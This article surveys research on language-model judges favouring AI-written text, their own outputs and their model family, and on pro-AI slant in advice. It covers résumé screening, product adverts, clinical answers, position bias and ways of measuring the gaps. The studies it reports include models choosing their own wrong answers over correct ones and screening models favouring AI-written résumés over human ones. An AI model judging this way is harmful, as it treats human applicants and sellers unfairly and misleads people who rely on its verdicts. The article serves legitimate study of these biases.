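# How language models favour AI-written work and AI options when they judge and advise

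## What it means for a model to favour AI

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers train it on a vast body of writing to predict, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue, and then train it further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People first used them mainly to write, but employers, teachers and journals now also use them to rank job applicants, mark essays and screen papers. A language model wrote much of the material being judged, and several research groups have found that models tend to pick machine-written text over human text with much the same content. Researchers have also found that, when giving advice, models rate AI careers and AI degrees more generously than official records warrant.

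In this field, a model that "favours" or "prefers" something picks it, or scores it higher, more often than expected from a stated baseline. Neither word implies that the model has wishes or loyalties.

### How a model becomes a judge

An applicant for an accounting job might ask a chatbot to write her résumé. The employer's software then puts the résumé into a prompt with the job description and an instruction, such as to rate her fit from 1 to 10. A language model writes a reply, and the software extracts the number. A language model asked to score a piece of work, or to choose between pieces of work, is a *model judge*. The judge can be the same model that wrote the résumé, with different instructions. Unless the prompt identifies the author, the judge can only infer who wrote the résumé from the text.

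*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main ways to use a language model as a judge. The model can score one text at a time, or it can compare two texts and pick the better one or declare a tie. Scoring a hundred applicants takes a hundred readings, while comparing every pair would take 4,950 comparisons. But individual scores can miss small differences, and they are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. With either method, the prompt can also include a correct answer to mark against. On a small set of maths questions, this reduced how often GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as right from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. Résumés have no correct answer to mark against, which causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

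It can also be hard to tell which item a model has chosen. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, let the model recommend one of two items in free prose, then sent that prose back in a separate query asking which item it had picked. GPT-3.5 made no clear choice in 44 of 220 product comparisons, and the researchers left such cases out of their ratios.

People trust model judges largely because their verdicts tend to match human ones. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and corrected for the agreement expected by chance. On the same set of chatbot answers, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human verdict 85 per cent of the time, but this was only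 about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Even a much higher figure would not show whether judges favour AI, because the remaining disagreements could all favour the same kind of author.

### Why each pair appears in both orders

A judge that compares two texts may show *position bias*, a tendency to favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the two answers were very similar, and then showing the pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65 per cent of cases. Claude-v1 did so in 24 per cent, and in 75 per cent it chose whichever answer came first.

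Newer judges show less position bias, though the improvement is uneven. Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and measured how far its rate of picking the first text differed from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, which chose one of the two positions about 69 per cent of the time. Repeating the test does not expose this bias, because a judge that always picked the first text would give the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both gave almost the same verdicts from run to run, yet they were the two most biased judges in the set.

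The size of the bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 deviated by only 0.041 on the chatbot answers that Norman and colleagues used. *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare summaries. The model's verdicts changed with the order on 908 pairs in a way that ties could not explain, and on 794 of those it chose the second summary both times. The two studies used different measures, so the comparison is only indicative. Still, an employer who checked a judge on one kind of text would know little about how it handles another.

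According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when two texts are close in quality. This matters for tests of whether models favour AI, because a fair test of authorship needs closely matched texts, with the same facts but different writers. The usual remedy, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026), is to swap the order and ask again. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won in both orders, and called everything else a tie. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) also counted a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win.

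Swapping stops position bias from helping either side, but it can also hide a real preference. Laurito and colleagues give an example. Suppose a judge takes the first text 80 per cent of the time whatever it says, and in the other 20 per cent picks the AI text nine times out of ten. With both orders shown, the AI text comes first in half the pairs, so the judge picks it in

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

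of all cases. An observer sees a mild 58 per cent, although the judge leans 90 per cent towards AI text whenever it attends to the content at all. A result near one half can therefore mean that a judge is even-handed or that it is hardly reading.

Scoring texts one at a time does not entirely avoid position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines this bias within the scoring instructions by shuffling the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores and the criteria.

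### One applicant, three tendencies

Suppose an applicant has GPT-4o write her résumé, an equally qualified rival writes his own, and the employer screens both résumés with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o ranks hers higher, one possible reason is *self-preference*, a model judge's tendency to favour text it wrote itself by more than quality explains. But GPT-4o may instead favour AI-written text in general, and this comparison cannot distinguish the two.

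So she applies to a second firm, which screens with a model from a different company. That model did not write her résumé, so self-preference cannot explain its choice. If it still ranks her résumé above equally good human-written ones, the cause is *AI-authorship preference*, a model judge's tendency to favour text written by any language model over human text, beyond what quality explains. Chen and colleagues point out that self-preference can be defined more broadly, as favouring text that merely resembles the judge's own. Under that definition, the two tendencies overlap whenever models write alike, but the narrow definition keeps them separate.

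Self-preference and AI-authorship preference harm different groups of job applicants. Self-preference hurts applicants who used a different model from the judge, as well as those who used none, and an employer can avoid it by screening with a model that few applicants write with. AI-authorship preference hurts applicants who used no chatbot, and switching to another language model as the judge may not help them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether models favour their own résumés over human ones and over other models' résumés, and called both self-preference. However, GPT-4o strongly favoured its own résumés over human ones but showed no consistent preference for them over other models' résumés, which looks more like AI-authorship preference than self-preference.

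When someone asks a chatbot which career to go into and it puts machine learning at the top of the list, the model may be favouring AI as a subject. A *pro-AI slant* is a model's tendency to recommend or overrate AI-related options, such as AI jobs, products, investments or automation. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) explicitly distinguishes this slant from a preference for AI-generated text. A model could have either without the other, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

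Press reports tend to confuse a preference for AI-written text with a model's preference for its own text. Laurito and colleagues tested whether models prefer items that language models describe, and their main results average over several writer models. VICE's *AIs Are Playing Favorites, and Humans Are Losing* called this "favoritism toward themselves". In Futurism's *New Research Finds That ChatGPT Secretly Has a Deep Anti-Human Bias*, Landymore moved within a few lines from a preference for AI-generated descriptions to GPT-4's bias towards "its own stuff". He also took the paper to suggest that AI-generated résumés are beating human ones, but the study included no résumés, only product adverts, abstracts of scientific papers and film plot summaries.

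### Bias that nobody intended

A model can favour AI without any developer having intended it. Laurito and colleagues based their experiment on older studies of hiring, in particular one by Carlsson and Rooth, who sent Swedish employers identical applications under Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names. Such a study can show discrimination without establishing what any employer was thinking, because it needs only a pattern of consequential choices that depends on who the candidate is and not on anything relevant to the choice. Laurito and colleagues apply that definition to models. They leave open whether the model recognises AI text as such. The human seller loses the sale whether the model treats a machine-like style as a sign that the product is good, which is a bad inference, or simply prefers that style for reasons unrelated to the task.

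Such a leaning could come from a model's training data or its design. *AI biases as asymmetries* describes bias in AI as asymmetry: training data over-represent some languages and perspectives, design choices add further asymmetries, and a model could not work without the uneven patterns it learns. Most of those patterns are harmless or useful. A pattern becomes a bias in the sense used here when it shifts a verdict for a reason that the task does not justify.

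Xu and colleagues stress that self-preference arises from the combination of two tools, the applicant's chatbot and the employer's screening model. Neither choice of tool is wrong in itself. An auditor who examined the screening model alone for unequal treatment by race or sex could pass it without testing for self-preference.

An apparent "bias against humans" may be familiar social prejudice rather than a new kind of bias. Human writing carries traces of class, nationality and schooling that machine prose mostly lacks, and models may be reacting to those traces in some of the human texts. Laurito and colleagues concede that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

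### Why "chosen more often" is not enough

The chatbot may have improved the applicant's résumé. A fair judge would then choose the chatbot's version more often, and a count of the judge's choices would look like favouritism.

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using maths problems, factual questions and computer code, where answers can be checked. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven others. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55 per cent of all comparisons. When exactly one answer in a pair was correct and the model chose its own, its choice was right 97 per cent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86 per cent of the time. Both figures are possible because a strong model is seldom wrong when the other model is right. Simply counting how often the model chose its own answer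 would have made too much of the 55 per cent and missed the 86 per cent.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) puts the same point in a formula. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the judge's own answer really is the better one, *u* the rate at which it picks itself when it should lose ("unearned credit"), and *m* the rate at which it picks itself when it should win ("recognized merit"). The excess of self-choices over deserved ones is then

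(1 − *a*) × *u* − *a* × (1 − *m*).

Suppose a judge's own answer is better than the rival answer in 80 per cent of cases. The judge picks its own answer in 90 per cent of those cases and in 40 per cent of the cases where the rival answer is better. It therefore wrongly picks its own answer in 8 per cent of all cases and wrongly picks the rival answer in another 8 per cent, so the excess is zero. The judge looks fair on average, even though it rejects two in five of the rival answers that are better than its own.

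Résumés and adverts have no answer key, so researchers need a substitute. Laurito and colleagues used the choices of 13 research assistants, who compared the same kinds of texts without knowing who had written them. The models picked the AI version more often than the assistants did in five of six comparisons. This works as a test of bias only if human readers would notice whatever real merit the AI text has. That is a reasonable assumption for adverts, which exist to persuade human readers, though 13 people is a small sample for a baseline.

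Career advice poses the same problem, because no one can say how often machine learning should appear in a list of promising careers. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore call its appearance "AI prominence". They use "bias" only for estimates they can check, such as a job's salary, which they compare with US government wage records.

### From chatbot tests to discrimination

The idea began as a concern about whether chatbots were being compared fairly. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for the possibility that a model acting as judge favours its own answers. GPT-4's win rate was 10 per cent higher when it judged itself than when humans judged it, and Claude-v1's was 25 per cent higher. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the data were limited, so Zheng and colleagues did not conclude whether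 the bias existed. They noted that a controlled test would be hard because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. By the time *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* appeared in 2024, the bias was routinely listed among the known faults of model judges, along with the advice not to let a model judge its own output.

In a paper first circulated in 2024, Laurito and colleagues shifted the concern from places on a leaderboard to the harm to anyone whose writing a model reads, who could lose sales, publications or jobs.

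The original suspicion, that models favour their own work, has become harder to defend in its simple form. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models pick story ingredients from a fixed list of ready-made sentences. The models then scored all the selections, including their own, without knowing which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher marks on average. The overall advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of each selection and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that put at least 81 per cent of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. However, the models had not written any of the sentences, so the experiment cannot show how a model judges its own prose.

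## Do models favour all AI text or only their own?

To tell whether models favour all AI text or only their own, researchers need several models that each judge the others' texts as well as their own. Laurito and colleagues had the same five models write and judge the texts: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. All five date from 2024 or earlier.

### Adverts, abstracts and film plots

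The experiment covered 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each had a human description, which was the seller's advert for products, the original abstract for papers and a Wikipedia plot summary for films. For products, GPT-4 reduced each human advert to a list of features, and each model wrote a new advert from the title and that list. For papers, each model read the full text without the abstract and wrote its own. The researchers told the models to match the length of the human abstract, because otherwise the models' abstracts were two or three times as long. For films, the models received only the title and year and had to rely on what they had learnt in training, so their summaries may not contain the same facts as the human ones.

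Each judge saw a human and an AI description of the same item, in both orders, and recommended one. The items were products, papers for a literature review and films to buy. For each type of text, six of the 13 research assistants made the same kind of choice. The table shows how often models and people chose the AI description.

| Item | AI writer | Models chose AI version | People chose AI version |
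|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap between people and models is by far the widest for products. People mostly rejected GPT-4's adverts, while each of the five models chose them 77 to 95 per cent of the time, according to Żatuchin's (2026) re-analysis of the data, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*.

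In the 2024 version of their paper, which did not yet include films, Laurito and colleagues called the product result a clear case of discrimination and the abstract result inconclusive. People disliked the AI adverts, so the models were probably not responding to merits that a human reader would also see. But people preferred GPT-4's abstracts to the human ones, so the models might have been picking the better writing. Style is also more relevant to judging papers, because an abstract is a sample of how the paper is written, whereas an advert's wording reveals little about the product.

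By 2025 the researchers measured bias as how much more the models preferred AI text than people did. By that measure the models were also biased when choosing between abstracts, because they chose GPT-4's version 17 percentage points more often than people did. The human figure comes from six readers, and the gap shows bias only if human preferences are a fair standard.

In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) questioned whether the judges in the experiment were responding to authorship. They were not told who wrote each text, so they may have responded only to a surface style that current models share. Yu also suspected that some of the human texts were less polished, in which case part of the preference for AI text would reflect a real difference in quality. Yu left open whether to correct the models or give more people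 access to them.

In their *Reply to Yu et al.* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues argued that experts had written most of the human adverts and abstracts, since online sellers often hire professionals and researchers work hard on their abstracts. They were willing to describe the result as a reaction to style, possibly a "halo effect" in which the AI style of a description makes the product itself seem better. They still regarded this as a mistake that harms human sellers.

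### Separating the writer from the judge

Both explanations assume that models share a taste. To test this, Żatuchin arranged the results for each type of text in a five-by-five grid, with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. Each cell gives the share of valid choices in which that judge picked that writer's text over the human text. The five cells on the diagonal show how often each judge picked its own writing. The three grids have 75 cells covering 21,828 valid choices, and every cell matches the published figures.

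A high figure on the diagonal proves little by itself. GPT-4's adverts may appeal to every judge, and some judges may lean towards AI text whoever wrote it. Żatuchin therefore treated each cell as a sum:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *γ*[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the share for writer *i* and judge *j*, and *μ* is the overall level. The term *a*ᵢ is how much judges in general favour that writer's texts, *b*ⱼ is how much that judge favours AI text in general, and *e*ᵢⱼ is noise. The bracket equals 1 when writer and judge are the same model and 0 otherwise, so *γ* is the *own-model premium*, the extra favour a judge shows its own text beyond what *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ account for.

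Suppose the overall level is 0.65, a writer's general appeal adds 0.15 and a judge's general leaning adds 0.05. The formula predicts a share of 0.85. If the writer and the judge are the same model and the actual share is 0.88, the extra 0.03 counts towards the premium. Each model appears once on the diagonal, so the general effects cancel out and the estimate of *γ* is the average of the five diagonal cells minus the average of the other twenty.

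Żatuchin used a permutation test to check whether a premium could be due to chance. If judges do not favour their own text, it should not matter which judge counts as each writer's "self". Żatuchin calculated *γ* for all 120 ways of pairing the five judges with the five writers. The *p*-value is the share of pairings that give a premium at least as large as the real one.

| Item | Average for own text | Average for other models' text | Premium | *p* |
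|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | 0.74 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | 0.07 |
| All three | – | – | +0.019 | 0.14 |

The pooled premium of +0.019 is 1.9 share points, where a *share point* is one percentage point of a judge's choices. Of the 120 pairings, 17 gave a premium at least as large. A writer's own model favoured its text more than any other judge did in only 4 of 15 cases, and we would expect 3 by chance. By comparison, the five models chose GPT-4's adverts 41 to 59 share points more often than people did. In this experiment, the preference for AI-written text is many times larger than any own-model premium.

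A small premium could still exist, as the upper bound on the pooled figure is 4.2 share points. If the true premium were five points, the pooled test would detect it 97 per cent of the time, but the film data alone would detect it only 42 per cent of the time. The film result is therefore inconclusive. It looks highly significant in a regression on the individual choices, but that regression treats the choices as independent, when whole cells can shift from run to run. GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54 per cent of the time in one run, 66 per cent in another and 70 per cent in the published one. Its unusable answers rose from 22 to 142 out of 500 over the same three runs.

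Position bias could also have hidden a model's extra preference for its own text, but on average it made almost no difference in the only four comparisons the records allowed. When Llama 3.1 judged its own adverts, position decided its choice in 72 per cent of pairs, against 26 per cent when other models judged the same adverts. This lowered Llama's rate of choosing its own adverts from 83 to 63 per cent. Yet when Żatuchin left out the pairs that position had decided, Llama chose its own adverts only 1.9 percentage points more often than the other judges did.

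Żatuchin declares a business interest in the question. He runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI engines describe brands. If all models favour the same writing, one text can suit every engine, but if each favours its own, a text tuned for one engine does worse with the others. The counts behind his figures are public, so anyone can check them.

### A larger premium in question answering

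In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) found stronger signs of self-preference in a different task. They gave a model a question and two passages of similar length, one from Wikipedia and one written by a language model. They kept only the cases in which exactly one passage led to the right answer. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 both to write passages and to answer the questions.

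When given a correct Wikipedia passage and an incorrect one it had written itself, no model answered correctly more than about 22 per cent of the time, even though each had answered all of those questions correctly from the Wikipedia passage alone. The models also favoured passages written by other models, but usually favoured their own most.

Żatuchin applied the same formula to this four-by-four grid and found a premium of +0.148. This is not directly comparable with the +0.019 above, because Tan and colleagues used a scale that runs from −1, for a model that always follows Wikipedia, to 1, for a model that always follows the AI passage. That is twice the range of an ordinary share, so +0.148 corresponds to roughly 7.4 percentage points. Four models allow only 24 pairings, and the real pairing gave the largest premium, for a *p*-value of 1 in 24.

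Even so, the models may favour their own passages for their content rather than their wording, because a passage that a model writes usually contains the answer the model would give anyway. The adverts avoid this problem, because the human and machine versions described the same product from the same facts. The models also favoured passages by the other model from the same developer almost as strongly as their own. On the scale from −1 to 1, the average was 0.595 for a model's own passages, 0.555 for those by the same developer's other model and 0.393 for those by the other developer's models.

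### Favouring relatives

Models from one developer, which researchers call a family, often share training data and methods. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour answers from their own family, using four families of freely downloadable models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge assessed its own answers. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments.

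Awuni and colleagues measured favouritism by comparing how much support different judges gave the same answers. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7 per cent support, while the other three judges gave them an average of 42.1 per cent. All four families' answers received more support from their own family's judge, with gaps ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaging 6.7. Comparing one judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other answers mostly picked up quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the set and Yi's the weakest. By that measure, Qwen looked heavily biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi looked unbiased.

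The lift did not shrink when the researchers accounted for human verdicts on the same answers, but its size is less certain. The judges picked a different winner in 55 per cent of pairs when the order changed, and the researchers counted those pairs as ties, which would hide any favouritism in them. Without the Qwen judge, the average lift falls to 3.7 points.

Other studies have found similar effects. Żatuchin reports that Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, used physicians' ratings as a reference and found lifts of 6.6 points among GPT models and 11.5 among Gemma models. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had twelve models that handle both images and text, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions.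 After the researchers adjusted for how well each model wrote and how generously each one scored, all twelve still favoured their own captions. Without self-preference, about half would be expected to score their own captions lower than those adjustments predict. Models within some families also favoured one another.

The effect does not appear in every case. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large models compared smaller models' feedback on stories. The Gemma judge favoured Gemma models by 3.8 points more than the other judges did, and the Llama judge favoured Llama models by 2.6 points more, but the Qwen judge favoured Qwen models by 2.8 points less. In Laurito and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose each other's texts slightly less often than the formula predicts. They were the only pair of models from the same developer, so the experiment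 could easily have missed an increase of the size that Awuni and colleagues found.

### Tests on models released in 2026

The strongest recent evidence of self-preference comes from medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash, and two Qwen models. All eight answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked the eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each.

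The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. If the others ranked an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the bias is +2. Because both ranks are for the same answer, writing well does not by itself make a model look biased. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect was just as large when the prompt gave no scoring criteria, and about half as large in 200 simulated consultations with patients.

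Other measures give different results for the same judges. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4 per cent of its rivals, but the other judges also put its answers first overall, and its bias was 0.97 places. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 5, than the other judges did, yet it ranked them 2.22 places higher. A strict judge can score its own work low and other work even lower, so the researchers relied mainly on ranks.

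Part of this self-preference may be a preference for models from the same family. Judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's verdicts on its own answers. But if judges treated answers from other models in their family like anyone else's, the average should have been only about 0.6. The higher figure suggests that these judges favour those models' answers almost as much as their own.

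These results are compatible with the small premium in the advert experiment, because the tasks differ. The judges of adverts chose between an AI text and a human one, never between their own text and another model's. The medical answers also differ in substance, not just style. A model that judges a treatment to be right will recommend it and favour answers that recommend it, so some of the 1.22 places may reflect agreement on medicine. Doctors' verdicts would help show whether the judges were right to prefer their own answers, but the physician review was incomplete when Ansari and colleagues reported their results.

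An earlier study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), had clinical specialists and three models judge the same pairs of answers. GPT-5.5 markedly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness. On a scale from −1 (the reverse of the specialists' ranking) to 1 (the same ranking), GPT-5.5 scored −0.20, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.27 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.47. The specialists' verdicts do not support the idea that GPT-5.5 rated its own answers higher simply because they were better.

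Not every recent test finds self-preference. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 score explanations of how parts of a neural network work. For the quality of the descriptions, the two judges gave their own model's work an average of 0.575 and each other's 0.59. For accuracy, they slightly favoured their own, with averages of 0.815 and 0.76. Żatuchin also cites a 2026 test in which Yang and colleagues gave 20 judges pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight judges favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

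All of these tests on 2026 models compare AI text with other AI text, so they cannot show whether the newest models still favour AI text over human text. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* provides some evidence on models newer than those in the advert experiment. It tested freely downloadable judges, including a Qwen3 model from 2025, and found that they preferred machine-written German clinical text to human-written text. The judges also showed strong position bias, and in a case study, replacing the expert panel with a model judge reversed the winner in 42 per cent of comparisons.

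## Telling better writing from authorship bias

AI text is sometimes better, so to detect bias, researchers must work out how often a fair judge would have picked it. This is difficult because they cannot observe quality directly.

### Two ways to measure the gap

Xu and colleagues use two measures from research on fair algorithms. The *raw selection gap* is the difference between how often the judge picks AI texts and how often it picks human ones. If P(picked | AI) stands for the probability that the judge picks a text, given that an AI wrote it, the gap is

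P(picked | AI) − P(picked | human).

The *quality-adjusted gap* makes the same comparison, but only among texts that deserve to win:

P(picked | AI, better) − P(picked | human, better).

Xu and colleagues apply these formulas to a judge's own text, but they work just as well for AI text in general.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of texts, each with one AI text and one human text. The AI text is better in 60 pairs, and the judge picks it in 57 of those. The human text is better in the other 40, but the judge picks the AI text in 23 of them.

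| | Pairs | Judge picks AI text | Judge picks human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text is better | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Human text is better | 40 | 23 | 17 |
| All pairs | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The raw gap is 80 − 20 = 60 points. The quality-adjusted gap counts only the texts that deserve to win. The judge picks 57 of the 60 AI texts in that group, or 95 per cent, but only 17 of the 40 human texts, or 42.5 per cent, so the adjusted gap is 95 − 42.5 = 52.5 points.

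An unbiased judge that is right 90 per cent of the time, whoever wrote the better text, picks the AI text correctly in 54 pairs and by mistake in 4. That makes 58 AI picks, compared with the biased judge's 80. Its raw gap is still 16 points, although its quality-adjusted gap is zero. A raw gap is therefore not evidence of bias until it has been compared with the gap an unbiased judge would produce. Overall accuracy is also a poor test of bias. The biased judge picks the better text in 74 of the 100 pairs, and an employer might be satisfied with that figure without noticing that most of the mistakes favour AI text.

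The quality-adjusted gap can mislead too. Suppose the better text in a pair is far better when an AI wrote it but only slightly better when a human did. A fair judge makes more mistakes when the texts are close in quality, so it would miss more of the better human texts and appear biased against them. The measure also depends on knowing which text is better.

### Asking people who do not know the author

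The most direct test is to have human readers judge the texts without knowing who wrote them. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model rating its own text above other texts that human readers consider equally good.

Xu and colleagues recruited 18 people online and showed each 30 pairs of résumé summaries in random order. The readers rated each summary for qualities such as clarity and conciseness, then chose the better one. Only three people judged each pairing of writers, so the results are imprecise. Based on the readers' judgements, Llama 3.3's preference for its own summaries over GPT-4o's was an estimated 13 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −22 to 47.

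A larger panel would narrow the interval, but it could still be wrong when it disagrees with a model, because people disagree with one another and have biases of their own. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, which found that biases towards authority and style are common in both human and model judges.

One reply to this objection comes from Laurito and colleagues' argument that an advert's style is weak evidence about the product it describes. The same could be said of a résumé and the person it describes. If two adverts give the same facts about the same lamp, a buyer has no reason to want the lamp more because one advert is better written. On this view, a fair judge would pick the AI advert in 50 of the 100 pairs above, and the whole raw gap of 60 points would be bias, without any need to measure human taste.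 For essays, good writing is part of what a judge should reward, so the quality-adjusted gap would be the better measure.

The bias that Laurito and colleagues found favours AI whether the models are compared with people or with an even split, but its size depends on the comparison. For GPT-4's adverts, the bias is 53 points compared with people and 39 compared with an even split, because people leaned towards the human adverts. For GPT-4's abstracts, it is 17 points compared with people and 28 compared with an even split, because people also preferred the AI abstracts.

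The reply about style does not settle every case, because a carefully written advert might be a sign of a careful seller. That sign is much weaker now that anyone can have a chatbot write one. Human employers also seem to favour polished writing, though that does not make them right to do so. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wiles and colleagues in which help from a writing algorithm improved applicants' résumés and increased hiring.

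The reply also works only if both texts contain the same facts. Xu and colleagues had models write only the free-text summary of each résumé and left the work history unchanged, because a model that rewrote everything might have invented qualifications.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Taste matters much less when a question has a right answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models that did better on a task were also better at telling a right answer from a wrong one, with correlations of 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for code. The better models also chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82.

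That second result does not by itself show that bias grows with ability, because much of strong judges' preference for their own answers is warranted. When exactly one answer in a pair was right and one of the two strongest models, Qwen2.5-72B or Llama 3 70B, chose its own, the choice was nearly always correct in maths, and correct 81 to 89 per cent of the time in the other two subjects.

Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but on maths and factual questions they were more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 52 per cent of the time overall, but 73 per cent of the time when its answer was wrong and the other was right. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a strong model to check work that people cannot easily check.

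Chen, Wei and colleagues expect the pattern to carry over to subjective tasks, partly because even a persuasive essay contains facts and logic that a judge can verify. That seems reasonable for an essay's facts but less convincing for its tone and structure, where AI and human writing may differ most and no answer key exists.

Checkable tasks can also show whether a model resists corrections to its own writing. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, used instructions that a computer program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. For each draft that broke an instruction, they found one small edit that the program confirmed fixed the fault without breaking anything else. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model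 did so in a new one. Neither model was told that the edit had passed the check.

Across 85 drafts by four mid-range models, the writers rejected 15.3 per cent of the good edits and the outsiders rejected 20.4 per cent. If models defended their own work, the writers should have rejected more. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −12.9 to 2.7), so the study found no sign of self-preference. When writers rejected a good edit, they almost always pointed to a flaw in it, and only one of 39 rejections amounted to preferring the original. However, GPT-4o-mini classified the rejections, and a model's stated reason may not be what drove its choice.

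Some outsiders were much stricter than others, which weakens the comparison. Rejection rates ranged from 9 to 44 per cent among the outsiders, but only from 14 to 18 per cent among the four writers. A writer's defensiveness may not show when the writer is compared with a strict outsider. Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, and they did not test the most capable models.

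Their first pilot also shows that a test can easily measure the wrong thing. Models accepted only about 44 per cent of good edits, whether they were told the draft was their own or another model's. In about half of the rejections, the model objected that the edit repeated another one on the list. When the next pilot offered only one edit per draft, acceptance rose to 84 per cent for both writers and outsiders.

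### Correcting for style, length and quality

Without an answer key, researchers can measure features of the texts and correct for them statistically. Xu and colleagues recorded each résumé summary's length, word choice, grammar and emotional tone, and how closely it matched the rest of the résumé. They then estimated a number, β, for how strongly the judge favoured its own text when those features were equal. They converted β into a quality-adjusted gap:

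e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β).

If β is 1, the judge picks its own text 73 per cent of the time and the other text 27 per cent, a gap of 46 points. If β is zero, there is no gap.

The correction cut DeepSeek-V3's preference for its own summaries over Llama 3.3's from 69 points to 15.5. But the method assumes that the measured features capture quality. If a summary is better because it picks the candidate's most relevant achievement, a word count won't measure that, and the correction will treat a deserved win as bias. The judge may also favour AI text because it contains long words, in which case correcting for them removes some of the bias the researchers set out to find.

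Spiliopoulou and colleagues instead correct for a separate judge's opinion of each text. According to Żatuchin's summary, they found that self-bias varies between models and is strongest in a few leading judges. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* objects that the method does not distinguish deserved from undeserved self-preference, which leaves the practical harm unclear.

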